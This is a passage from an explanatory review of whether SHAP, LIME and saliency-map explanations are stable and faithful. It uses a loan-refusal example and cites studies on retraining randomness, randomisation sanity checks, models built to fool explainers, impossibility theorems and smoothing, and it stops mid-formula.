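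In the study, how stable CatBoost looked beside the random forest depended on the measure. CatBoost was almost as stable by CIES, but it scored only 0.307 against the random forest's 0.839 by the local Lipschitz estimate, which Văduva and colleagues converted to a scale from 0 to 1. They argue that CatBoost's instability lies in unimportant features, to which CIES gives little weight. However, CatBoost still scored 0.892, against 0.899 for the random forest, when they gave every feature equal weight, which casts doubt on that explanation.

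The units may explain the gap better. By default, common SHAP software reports attributions on a log-odds scale for models like CatBoost and as probabilities, which are usually smaller numbers, for random forests. Multiplying every attribution by ten also multiplies the Lipschitz estimate by ten, but it leaves CIES unchanged because CIES divides by the size of the explanation. If Văduva and colleagues kept the default settings, part of the gap comes from the difference in units rather than from stability.

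They also claim that their rank weights distinguish between models better than equal weights do, but the gap between the most and least stable models was larger with equal weights (0.133) than with rank weights (0.079). Their evidence is a statistical test showing that the two versions of the score differ in all 24 combinations. A version that was always slightly higher would pass that test even if it distinguished between models no better.

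Despite its title, the paper has no data on trust. Văduva and colleagues assert that a manager who receives inconsistent explanations will distrust the system whatever the cause, but they recruited no participants to test this. The word "credibility" in the name of the index reflects a hypothesis about how people would react. CIES measures how far SHAP values move under one kind of noise, and a model can have a perfect score even if its explanations are worthless.

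### Retraining or rerunning?

Software can compute exact SHAP values for tree models, but for many other models it has to estimate them by sampling. Explaining the same case several times shows how much the sampling affects the result. A catalogue of metrics from DFKI, a German AI research centre, describes two ways to compare the runs: counting how often they give identical explanations, or calculating how much the attributions vary.

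Hwang and colleagues wanted to know how much of the variation in SHAP explanations comes from sampling the background data and how much from retraining the model. Both processes depend on a seed, the starting number for a computer's random choices. The researchers first kept a model fixed and explained each case with five different seeds for the background data. Separately, they trained the model with different seeds and kept the explanation settings the same. They did this for several kinds of model on four datasets, two with fewer than 1,000 records and two with about 45,000.

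On the small datasets, which included the German credit data, retraining generally changed the explanations more than rerunning SHAP did, probably because a model trained on few examples depends more on chance. On the large datasets, rerunning SHAP changed them more. A lender that wants steadier explanations can work on the explanation software if most of the variation comes from rerunning. If it comes from retraining, a better explanation method may accurately reflect real differences between the models.

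Hwang and colleagues could not fully separate the two sources of variation. SHAP also randomly chooses which combinations of features to examine, and their seed did not fully control that choice. The variation they attribute to the explainer therefore includes some of this randomness as well as the effect of changing the background data.

Their results also show that Alice's case, in which two runs shared none of their top three reasons, was unusual. For the same type of model, a neural network called FT-Transformer, the feature with the largest average attribution ranked first in about 96% to 97% of runs across the German credit test cases. The same method was less dependable on a large credit dataset called Give Me Some Credit, where the corresponding feature ranked first in 70.2% of runs and two runs had different top features in 42.9% of comparisons.

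Here too, the result depends on the measure. Hwang and colleagues judged whether a difference was large by comparing it with the differences that artificial, partly random explanations would produce. Practically 0% of the comparisons exceeded this reference level when measured by the ordinary distance between attributions. When measured by the overlap between the top three features, 10% to 65% exceeded it on Give Me Some Credit, depending on the model and on which of three sampling methods supplied the background data. When features have similar attributions, a tiny shift can change their order, so the top three can change even though the attribution values barely do.

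The 0% figure partly reflects the choice of reference. The artificial explanations for the distance measure all had a total attribution of 0.4, so a real explanation with much smaller attributions could stay below the reference level even if its ranking were completely scrambled. People usually receive a ranked list, so the overlap is more relevant to them.

Hwang and colleagues found that explanations were generally more stable when the model was more confident in its decision. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, however, explanations for predictions above 90% or below 10% sometimes varied more than those for predictions near 50%. A loan officer therefore cannot rely on the model's confidence to tell whether the reasons would change if the explanation were generated again.

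Checking stability directly takes a lot of computing. One set of explanations for 9,000 test cases in that dataset took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, and five sets took five times as long. A lender that only needs to check one refusal would need much less computing.

### Training randomness in language models

Retraining a model on the same data can change its explanations. In *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (2024), researchers trained CamemBERT, a French language model, to classify newspaper articles as news or opinion. They trained it 200 times on the same 8,000 articles, changing only the random seed, and kept 100 versions whose accuracy did not differ significantly. The explanations of the same article still differed between these versions.

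Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert (2025), in *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, asked how to measure such differences. They used only articles that all 100 versions classified the same way. Their explanation method, which scores each word's relevance, has no random element, so any variation in the explanations came from training.

They compared two measures. The signal-to-noise ratio divides the variation between words in the average explanation by the variation between models for each word. The other measure is the correlation between each model's explanation and the average explanation. Suppose two models give three words the relevance scores (4, 3, 2) and (2, 1, 0). The average is (3, 2, 1), and both models' scores correlate with it perfectly. If the two scores for the middle word are swapped, the explanations become (4, 1, 2) and (2, 3, 0). The average is the same and the two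 scores for each word are still two points apart, so the signal-to-noise ratio does not change. But the models now give different words the highest score, and each model's correlation with the average falls to about 0.65.

The first pair in this example also shows that correlation misses constant differences between scores. One model gives every word two points more than the other, but the correlation is perfect because the pattern is the same. Bogaert and colleagues recommend using correlation to compare many models or texts, then plotting the scores for individual words to see where they vary.

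Bogaert and colleagues applied this to CamemBERT models trained either by adjusting the whole network or by freezing most of it and adjusting only the final part, which makes the classification. For one article, they listed the seven most relevant words for each of 100 models. The lists for the partly frozen models contained only ten different words in total, whereas those for the fully trained models contained most of the words in the text. The researchers expected the partly frozen models to vary less, since training changes far fewer of their parameters. Because this comparison covers only one article, it doesn't show how large the difference usually is.

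Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, looked for the causes of this variation, again training 200 models for each task. In the simplest task, the models classified sentences by whether they contained the name "John" or "James". Explanations were almost perfectly stable across training runs, and they singled out the name. Shuffling the words in each sentence made the explanations slightly less stable.

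Then Loncour and colleagues replaced "James" with a random word, so that only the absence of "John" identified the second class. The models still classified every sentence correctly, but the average correlation for that class fell to about 0.7. The explanation method can assign relevance only to words that are present, so it could not point to the missing name. Some of the instability therefore arose because this form of explanation could not express the model's reason. A similar problem could arise if a lender refused Alice because her file had no record of past loans and the explanation could list only what the file contained.

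Stability also differed between realistic tasks. Explanations were more stable for models that separated astrophysics abstracts from mathematics abstracts than for those that separated news from opinion. Loncour and colleagues suggest this is because the two sciences have more distinctive vocabulary, but the tasks also differed in language and text length, so the cause is uncertain. Whatever the cause, a stability score from one task is a poor predictor of stability on another.

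All these models stay fixed after training, but others keep learning while in use, and their users may see a long sequence of explanations. *Consistency of Explanations in Evolving Supervised Learning Contexts* proposes an index that compares each sudden change with earlier explanations, and tests on simulated data suggest that it can locate such changes. These tests don't show whether users would find the changes disturbing. Bogaert and colleagues say that how stable explanations must be to be plausible "remains unknown", and they suggest an experiment with human annotators, whose own explanations may vary just as much.

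### Should cases with the same label share an explanation?

The measures so far compare explanations of the same case or of nearly identical ones. *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (Sakib, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares explanations of all inputs with the same label. Its Explanation Stability Score is the average cosine similarity between the SHAP values of each pair of these inputs. Sakib, Wang and colleagues describe a low score as a sign that the model reasons inconsistently.

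The assumption behind this score is hard to defend because two inputs can get the same prediction for different reasons. One film review might be positive because it calls the acting superb, and another because it calls the jokes hilarious, so a faithful explanation should name different words for each. Likewise, a lender might refuse one applicant for a low income and another for a very long loan, and its explanations should reflect that difference. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola restricted their estimate to nearby inputs for this reason, noting that nobody should expect uniform explanations for very distant ones.

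For text, the meaning of similarity between explanations is unclear. If the calculation matches words by position, it compares the fourth word of one review with the fourth word of another, even if the two are unrelated. If it matches them by vocabulary, two reviews with no words in common score zero, even if the model treats praise the same way in both.

Sakib and colleagues tested three language models on film reviews. On one test set, BERT had a stability score of 0.1097, close to zero. RoBERTa had the highest score, 0.1995, but its explanations seemed to matter less to its predictions than BERT's did. Hiding the five words with the largest SHAP values lowered RoBERTa's confidence by only 0.0025 on average, compared with 0.0199 for BERT.

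Sakib and colleagues also replaced some words with synonyms, and BERT's score fell to 0.0945. They conclude that its explanations are sensitive to paraphrasing. But they recalculated the score among the paraphrased reviews and did not compare any review with its own paraphrase. The average similarity between reviews could stay the same even if every explanation changed completely, and it could fall just because the synonyms made the reviews less alike. A direct test would compare each review's explanations before and after the words were replaced, and check that the prediction had stayed the same.

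## Can a stable explanation be wrong about the model?

Suppose Alice's lender installs an explanation program that prints "income" as the reason for every refusal, without consulting the credit model. Its explanations are perfectly stable because they stay the same when someone reruns the program, makes a small correction to the form, or retrains the model. If the program gives income a fixed score and every other feature zero, its local Lipschitz estimate is 0 and its CIES is 1, the best possible values. It will even be right about some applicants, since the model refuses some people mainly because of their income, but nobody can learn anything about the model from it.

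No lender would knowingly buy such a program, but some real explanation methods come close to it, and their output looks much more convincing.

### Explanations that outlive the model

One way to detect a constant explainer is to change the model drastically and see whether the explanation changes too. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested several methods this way. These methods produce saliency maps, which mark the important pixels in an image. They took Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and replaced its learned weights with random numbers. They started with the layers nearest the output and worked down in 17 steps until no learned weights remained. At each step they compared the new maps with the originals.

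In a separate test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a seven might be labelled "two". They then trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such networks do no better than chance on new images. The researchers compare the shuffling to assigning diagnoses to CT scans at random. An explanation that stayed the same after that could not have been explaining how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

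Plain gradient maps changed substantially in both tests, as did maps from GradCAM, a method that highlights broader regions. But maps from Guided Backpropagation hardly changed when the weights changed. This method computes gradients as the plain method does, but discards negative ones on the way back through the network, which makes the maps cleaner. Its map of a bird still outlined the bird after the network had lost everything it had learned about birds.

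Edge detectors, which mark sharp transitions in a picture without using any model, produce maps very similar to these. Their maps are also plausible, because most people would expect a bird classifier to rely on a bird's outline.

Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, then multiplies the total by the difference between the two images. After randomisation, the bird was still visible in the map, but the signs of the attributions were so scrambled that their rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero.

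The shape survived because of the multiplication. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, every background pixel is zero, so its attribution is zero whatever the weights are. A person glancing at the map would see the digit and might think the model had learned it.

Many methods do respond to the weights. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), every method that left the gradients unmodified, including a version of SHAP for neural networks, responded to the weights when tested on images.

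### How much the randomisation test proves

Later researchers kept the idea behind the test but questioned some of the conclusions drawn from it. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that a handwritten digit is usually the only object in its image, so even a random network may respond to the digit. The map can then look the same before and after randomisation even if the saliency method is not at fault.

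Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which only part of the image matters. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the network had to name the object that came from a particular group. Guided Backpropagation highlighted both objects for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one. It therefore passed the kind of test it had previously failed. The evidence is largely example images, which show that the method can respond to what a model has learned but not how reliably it does so.

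Another problem lies in how the test scores similarity. A common choice is the structural similarity index (SSIM), a measure of how alike two images are. For two maps $A$ and $B$, it contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the maps, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a constant. If both maps are random static, the covariance is about zero and the factor is small. Low similarity counts as success in this test, so, as Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out, a method that produced pure noise would do very well. Stability measures reward a program that always prints "income", and this one rewards a program that prints a reason at random.

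Binder and colleagues also showed that randomising only the upper layers leaves part of the model intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no layer above them can, and a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation, so some similarity between the two maps is correct. They also tested faithfulness by blurring the regions each method marked as important and measuring the effect on the network's output. Guided Backpropagation clearly beat three gradient-based methods that do better under randomisation.

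Recent papers use the test more cautiously. *Playing the network backward* (2026) deliberately leaves out SSIM, and *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses the test to complement other diagnostics. As with stability, the result can depend on the measure. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), cosine similarity suggested that one kind of map clearly failed the test, but two other measures did not. After full randomisation, the map's cosine similarity with the original was 0.963, but the rank correlation between image patches had become negative, and the top tenth of patches overlapped by 0.109, about what chance would produce. Cosine similarity is a poor guide for smooth maps with no negative values, because any two of them point in roughly the same direction.

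According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a method must pass randomisation checks to count as an explanation, but passing them is not enough. It is easy to invent a worthless method that passes. For example, a program could choose Alice's reason using the last digit of the first number stored in the lender's model. The reason would be the same on every rerun and would usually change after someone randomised the weights, but it would mean nothing.

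### A biased model with harmless reasons

LIME and SHAP do respond to the model, since they run altered cases through it and record the results. But many of the altered cases are unlike any real person. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that a dishonest developer could exploit this. They built models that discriminated against real people but not in the artificial cases, and then applied LIME and SHAP to those models.

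One underlying model classified criminal defendants in Florida by race alone, and another classified German loan applicants by gender alone. For the disguised versions, LIME ranked a harmless feature first for every defendant in the test set and for 91% of the loan applicants. In the loan data, that feature was the loan rate as a percentage of income, so a typical applicant refused because of gender would have read that the loan was too expensive for their income.

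SHAP was harder to mislead than LIME. When the disguise used one harmless feature, it worked for 84% of the defendants and 85% of the loan applicants, but with two it worked for only 67% of the defendants. Slack and colleagues attribute this to the rule that SHAP values must add up to the difference between the prediction and the average, which tends to spread the attributions over several features. Models built to mislead SHAP also reproduced the original biased decision for only 91% of the defendants and 80% of the loan applicants, whereas those built to mislead LIME reproduced it every time.

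The false explanations were stable at least when the settings of LIME and SHAP changed. Using the data on defendants, Slack and colleagues varied the size of LIME's neighbourhood, its distance measure, and the number of background profiles that SHAP uses, and the explanations still hid the model's real reasons equally well. An auditor who checked the explanations by varying these settings would have found them reassuringly stable.

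Slack and colleagues built their models to deceive, so the experiment gives no reason to think that the basis for ordinary credit models' decisions is hidden in this way. But an auditor cannot assume that a model's developers acted in good faith, and later work such as *SHLIME* (2025) explores ways to counter such deceptive models.

### What exact attributions leave open

People can draw the wrong conclusion from an attribution even when the model isn't designed to mislead and the calculation is exact. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves a limit for methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the case and its average output over the background data. It is linear if the attributions for a model made by adding parts together equal the sums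 of the attributions for those parts. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear, though Integrated Gradients uses a baseline input in place of background data.

A small example shows the difficulty. Suppose a credit model looks only at income, and the background data consist of two people, who earn £30,000 and £55,000. Alice earns £50,000, and her lender might be using either of these models:

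| Income | Risk of default, model A | Risk of default, model B |
|---|---|---|
| £30,000 | 80% | 20% |
| £50,000 (Alice) | 70% | 70% |
| £55,000 | 20% | 80% |

Under both models the two background applicants have an average risk of 50%, so a complete method must give Alice's income the remaining 20 points. But raising her income to £55,000 would cut her risk to 20% under model A and increase it to 80% under model B. Someone who saw only the 20 points could not tell which model had assessed her. Rerunning SHAP would not help, because the figure contains no sampling error.

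The theorem makes this general. Consider any procedure that uses only the attributions to decide between two hypotheses about how the model behaves near a case, such as "a higher income would help" and "a higher income would not help". Let its sensitivity be its worst-case chance of a correct answer when the first hypothesis is true, and its specificity the worst-case chance when the second is true. Then

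$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \leq 1.$$

A coin toss scores 1. The procedure cannot do better because it receives the same attributions from model A and model B, so it must be equally likely to output "would help" in both cases.

The theorem assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to contain pairs like A and B, a condition neural networks easily meet. It also assumes that the background data reach beyond the neighbourhood in question, so that differences farther away can offset a difference near Alice. The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, because a single weight fixes the effect of income everywhere. For a vanishingly small change in income, a plain gradient gives the answer directly, but gradients are not complete.

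This result concerns the worst case and does not show that SHAP misleads people about most models. The 20 points correctly describe how far Alice's income moves her from the average, but it is a mistake to read them as advice. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that people first decide what they want to know and then query the model repeatedly to find out. For example, the lender can enter £55,000 to see whether it would be enough for Alice.

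### When agreement counts as evidence

Scientists often trust a result because they can reach it by different methods. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, apply this reasoning to explanations and quote the biologist Richard Levins, who wrote that "truth is the intersection of independent lies". If LIME, SHAP and a saliency map have different faults but all point to Alice's income, their faults alone probably didn't produce the agreement.

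Schuster and Boge ask that methods with the same purpose give the same explanation for the same case, and different explanations for clearly different cases or models. Each method must also meet both conditions on its own. The constant explainer fails the second condition because it gives everyone the same reason. They count the maps that changed little when the network's weights were randomised as a similar failure, since a trained network and a random one are very different models. They allow exceptions, because two very different applicants may both earn too little.

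How much agreement between two methods proves depends on whether their errors are independent. Suppose each method finds the main reason for 70% of applicants and otherwise picks one of nine wrong features at random. If their errors are independent, both methods are right in 49% of cases and agree on the same wrong feature in 1%, so a reason they agree on is right 98% of the time. Now suppose a shared fault leads both to the same wrong feature in 20% of cases. If their errors are otherwise independent and each method is still right for 70% of applicants overall, a reason they agree on is right only about 75% of the time, slightly more often than either method alone.

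Many pairs of explanation methods are prone to some of the same errors, although Schuster and Boge think that SHAP, LIME and saliency maps are, at first sight, prone to different ones. Integrated Gradients and the simpler method of multiplying the gradient by the input both carry the shape of the image into the map, so both can show a digit that the model ignores. Adebayo and colleagues cite a proof that two further methods, DeepLift and a form of layer-wise relevance propagation, are equivalent to multiplying gradient by input in certain networks. If all three highlight the same pixels in such a network, their agreement is not independent confirmation. Arithmetic also forces any two complete methods that use the same background data to give Alice's income 20 points under models A and B.

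LIME and SHAP have a partly shared weakness because both rely on artificial cases. Slack and colleagues found that models designed to mislead SHAP also misled LIME to varying degrees, but models designed to mislead LIME did not mislead SHAP. Comparing the two methods would therefore have exposed some of the disguised models, as Schuster and Boge would expect. Comparing SHAP with a direct experiment, in which someone changes an applicant's income and reruns the model, would be more informative because the two have less in common.

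Schuster and Boge accept that all the methods may agree and still be wrong. Their paper is purely conceptual, and they leave it to future experiments to measure how closely their conditions track correct explanations.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) make the bolder claim in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that a robust interpretation should help uncover a faithful explanation. They focus mostly on interpretations of a model's internal parts. For them, a robust interpretation must, among other things, still hold for inputs unlike the training data. This is much harder to achieve than similar SHAP values after a £100 correction to Alice's income.

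One of Lee and colleagues' own examples shows why robustness may not be enough. A model translates an English sentence about a doctor into Spanish using the masculine article "el", and a researcher finds a neuron that controls the article. If all the doctors in the training data are men and all the men are doctors, the neuron might respond to either property. Lee and colleagues say both interpretations are reproducible, and researchers can decide between them only by testing their different predictions about unfamiliar cases, such as a female doctor. They call reproducibility necessary but not sufficient for acting on an interpretation.

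The support offered for a link between robustness and faithfulness is a reference to earlier work, with no new experiment. Stability is evidence of faithfulness only if faithful explanations are stable more often than unfaithful ones, which may well be true across reruns but is doubtful across retraining. A faithful explanation sometimes has to change when the model does, whereas an edge detector gives the same map however the model changes.

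### Faithfulness has no single test

It would be easier to find out how often stable explanations are faithful if researchers agreed on how to measure faithfulness. Dembinsky and colleagues class the weight-randomisation test as one way to measure it. Guided Backpropagation does badly on that test but well when someone blurs the important regions. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, examined why such conflicts arise. They began with three established criteria, where $s(x)$ is the model's score for case $x$:

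- Infidelity treats the attributions $\phi$ as predictions of how the score will change. It is the average of $(\phi^\top I - [s(x) - s(x-I)])^2$ over a chosen set of changes $I$ to the input, and lower is better.
- Sufficiency is $s(x) - s(x^R)$, the fall in the score when only the features $R$ named in the explanation remain. Lower is better.
- Comprehensiveness is $s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R})$, the fall in the score when those features are removed. Higher is better.

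Shanklin and colleagues built a model with four yes-or-no features and a case with a score of 20. Removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compared three explanations of this case, using the two highest-ranked features in each to measure sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

| Attributions for the four features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
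|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation ranks first on one criterion. The one in the top row exactly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, but its two leading features alone produce a score of only 1. This can happen because the features interact. Removing the third feature lowers the score by 2 points and removing the fourth lowers it by 1, but removing both lowers it by 19. The example proves that the criteria can reverse each other's rankings, but Shanklin and colleagues built it for that purpose, so it doesn't show how often this happens with real models.

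They argue that the criteria disagree because the general idea of faithfulness is incomplete. A list of features given as reasons may mean that the decision depended on them, or that they were enough to produce it. An explanation can be accurate in one sense and inaccurate in the other, so choosing a criterion also means choosing what the explanation claims.

The choice affects the notices that US lenders must send when they refuse credit. The official interpretation of Regulation B requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered, but it does not prescribe a single method for selecting them. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed using a form of Shapley value to name the factors with the largest contributions.

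Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant who has a short credit history and is using a large share of the available credit. Together these two facts add 4 points to the model's risk score, but neither adds anything without the other. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The procedure divides the 4 points equally, giving each fact 2, so a notice with two reasons names missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting the figure for credit use alone would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either of the named factors. If the lender had recorded that figure wrongly, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

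Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would work in this case but fail in others. When two problems are present and either is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one changes nothing, so both rank as having no effect.

Despite these disagreements, some explanations are indefensible. If income played no part in an applicant's refusal, the constant explainer does badly on all three criteria. Changing the income does not move the score as predicted, keeping only the income does not maintain the score, and removing the income does not lower it.

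## Can explanations be made more stable without becoming less faithful?

Researchers have several ways to make explanations more stable. Whether these methods make the explanations less faithful depends largely on why they were unstable.

Suppose a lender's model refuses applicants who earn at least £40,000 if they have heavy debts, regardless of their savings. It refuses applicants who earn less if they have low savings, regardless of their debts. Two applicants, one earning £40,100 and the other £39,900, both have heavy debts and low savings. The model refuses both.

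The two applications are nearly identical and both were refused, so a measure of stability under small input changes would favour giving both people the same reason. But the model refused the first applicant because of debt and the second because of savings. Paying off their debts would get the first applicant approved but not the second. If both received the same letter, whether it named debt, savings or both, it would give at least one of them a false reason.

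The lender could give both people a stable and correct explanation by sending them the full rule, but few real models have a rule short enough to fit in a letter. A feature attribution cannot express a rule because it contains only a number for each feature.

Exact SHAP values do not solve the problem either. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) shows that, for models that switch between features in this way, exact Shapley values give credit to features the model did not use for the case in question. Suppose half of the background applicants earn at least £40,000, half have heavy debts and half have low savings, all independently. The model refuses 50% of them, so SHAP has 50 points to distribute. For the applicant on £40,100, it gives 37.5 to debt, 12.5 to savings and none to income. Savings gets a share because the SHAP calculation also includes what the model would do if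 the income were unknown. For the applicant on £39,900, the figures for debt and savings swap.

Amoukou and Brunel propose dividing cases into regions where the same features matter and giving everyone in a region the same explanation, so explanations would change only at the borders between regions. However, the method places a new case in the nearest region, so it could put someone close to £40,000 in the wrong one.

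### Error or information?

When neither the model nor the case has changed, differences between reruns are errors from random sampling. An explanation can also change because the model treats two cases differently, as it does around £40,000, or because retraining has altered the model. These changes reflect differences in the model's behaviour, and an explanation that leaves them out is less accurate.

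*Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a review of LIME variants, points out that the person who receives the explanation usually cannot tell these apart. The person running the software can tell them apart by checking how much the results move when nothing has changed. Patel compared this "noise floor" with the effect of recording ages in bands. The SHAP value for age moved by more than the noise floor with all six ways of banding, but the LIME value did so with only two.

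Banding may still have affected LIME in the other four results. Patel used the same random seed before and after banding, which cancels some of the sampling error, whereas the noise floor comes from comparing runs with different seeds. A real effect could therefore be smaller than the floor. But someone comparing one LIME run from before banding with one from after, each with a different seed, could not have distinguished such an effect from chance.

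Another approach is to compare the change in the explanation with the change in the model's behaviour. *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (2022) proposes dividing the percentage change in the explanation by the change in the input, in the model's internal values, or in its output. The two applicants above receive the same output, so dividing by the change in output would class their explanations as extremely unstable, even though both are perfectly faithful. The internal values might reveal the switch from savings to debt, but an outside auditor may not have access to them.

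### Removing the sampling error

Fixing the random seed hides sampling error without reducing it. If an attribution is five points too high, it will be five points too high on every run.

Drawing more samples reduces the error, typically in proportion to the square root of their number. If the typical error is 4 points with 1,000 samples, it is about 2 points with 4,000 and 1 point with 16,000. This takes more computing time but does not make the explanation less faithful. Better-chosen samples can help too. *Green LIME* notes that many of LIME's samples are copies so far from the case that they get almost no weight, and applies the statistical theory of experimental design to the problem.

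The explanations will still differ on either side of £40,000, as they should, however many samples the lender draws. More samples also will not remove the 12.5 points that exact SHAP assigns to savings.

### Averaging over nearby cases

Many researchers average explanations over nearby inputs to reduce instability that comes from the model. The best-known method is SmoothGrad, which adds random noise to many copies of an image, computes a gradient map for each copy and averages the maps.

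The lender could similarly average the correct explanations for all incomes within £1,000 of the applicant's. For an applicant with an income of £40,100, 55% of that range lies above £40,000. The table shows how each explanation divides the credit between debt and savings.

| Explanation | Applicant on £40,100 | Applicant on £39,900 |
|---|---|---|
| What the model used | Debt 100%, savings 0% | Debt 0%, savings 100% |
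| Exact SHAP | Debt 75%, savings 25% | Debt 25%, savings 75% |
| Average over nearby incomes | Debt 55%, savings 45% | Debt 45%, savings 55% |

The averaged explanations are the most alike and the least accurate, but averaging can also make an explanation more accurate. Suppose another model's risk score is $-x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$ plus a constant, where $x$ is income in thousands of pounds. The score falls by one point for every extra £1,000, apart from ripples a hundredth of a point high. The ripples are so steep that the gradient ranges from −11 to +9. At some incomes, the gradient can therefore suggest to an applicant that earning more raises the risk, although an extra £5,000 would lower it by about 5 points. Averaging the gradient over a few hundred pounds gives about −1, which is far more useful.

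Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, worked out when averaging helps. They measured stability by max-sensitivity, the largest change in the explanation within a fixed distance of the input. A constant explainer has the best possible score, so they also required low infidelity, meaning that the explanation predicts changes in the score well. If $\Phi$ is an explanation method and $\Phi_k$ is its average over neighbours $z$, weighted by their closeness $k(x,z)$ to the case $x$, then under certain conditions

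$$\text{INFD}(\Phi_k, x) \leq \frac{C_2}{1-2\sqrt{C_1}} \int \text{INFD}(\Phi, z)\, k(x,z)\, dz.$$

The integral is the average infidelity of the original explanations in the neighbourhood. $C_1$ is small when the explanations vary much more than the model's behaviour does, and $C_2$ is small when the explanations' errors point in different directions and cancel out. If $C_1 = 0.04$ and $C_2 = 0.5$, the fraction is about 0.83, so averaging is sure to bring infidelity below the neighbourhood's average. The bound is informative only if $C_1$ is below 0.25. In the £40,000 example, the original explanations vary exactly as much as the model does, so $C_1$ is 1 and the bound is uninformative.

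In experiments on handwritten digits, Yeh and colleagues found that smoothing plain gradient maps made them more stable and more faithful, cutting max-sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. On ImageNet photographs, smoothing a version of these maps roughly halved max-sensitivity, from 1.16 to 0.59, but barely changed infidelity, which fell from 0.25 to 0.24. They also tested an explanation designed to minimise infidelity. On ImageNet, it was by far the most faithful, with an infidelity of 0.04, but also the least stable, with a max-sensitivity of 1.33.

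They also asked 16 people to work out what a model relied on. Each image had a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other, and one model used the picture while another used the caption. People answered correctly 47% of the time with plain gradient maps, 50% with smoothed ones, and 88% with the explanation that minimised infidelity. Guessing would give 50%, so people did no better than guessing with the smoothed maps.

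Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, put more emphasis on the loss of faithfulness. They prove that the robustness of a model determines the robustness of its explanations, so a robust model's explanations are already robust. For other models, smoothing produces more robust explanations but can make them less faithful, which they prove for SmoothGrad. This is compatible with Yeh and colleagues' finding that a modest amount of smoothing can improve both robustness and faithfulness.

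According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, the real tension is between fidelity at one point and fidelity averaged over a neighbourhood. In the ripple example, the exact gradient correctly predicts the effect of a ten pence raise, while the average correctly predicts the effect of a £5,000 raise, which is what an applicant wants to know. By the same reasoning, the applicant on £40,100 wants to know what paying off debts would do at that income, and averaging over other incomes would show the effect for other people instead.

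More recent work on images has also found a trade-off between robustness and locating the relevant part of the image. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) averages over noisy copies of an image to guarantee that a pixel's importance will not change under small alterations. For maps taken from a network's final layer, plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation were the most robust, but they located the relevant part about as well as random maps. For maps of the input pixels, the same two methods were among the best at locating it but had almost no guaranteed robustness. RISE, which hides random parts of an image and records the effect, offered the best balance.

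### Training a smoother model

The lender could smooth the model instead of the explanations, by replacing the sharp rule with a gradual one. Up to £35,000, the model would use only savings. From £45,000, it would use only debt, and in between it would shift steadily from one to the other. At £40,100 it would give debt a weight of 51% and savings 49%, and at £39,900 the reverse. The two explanations would be almost the same, as they were after averaging, but they would now be correct.

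Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) compare smoothing a network's gradient maps with training a smoother network in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*. They regard a smoothed map as an exact explanation of a different, smoother function, and call the difference between the two functions' gradients the explanation gap. They estimate this gap by measuring how much fine detail a method removes from the plain gradient map. Most image networks contain units called ReLUs, whose response bends sharply at zero. For a ReLU network, SmoothGrad lowered the average score for fine detail from 0.390 to 0.286, leaving a gap of 0.104. When they trained a network with softplus, a rounded version of ReLU, its plain gradient maps scored 0.202 with no gap.

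This is a limited test of faithfulness. Plain gradients have no gap by definition, and the estimate compares only how much detail two maps contain, not where it appears. Guided Backpropagation also had a gap of zero on the softplus network, even though its maps can stay largely the same after a model's weights are randomised.

Meyer and colleagues wanted explanations to change less when a lender retrains its model on new data. Their theory points to softplus and to weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training. If $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the model's weights before and after the data change from $D_1$ to $D_2$, then

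$$\lVert \theta_2 - \theta_1 \rVert_2 \leq \sqrt{\frac{L\, d(D_1, D_2)}{\gamma}} + C,$$

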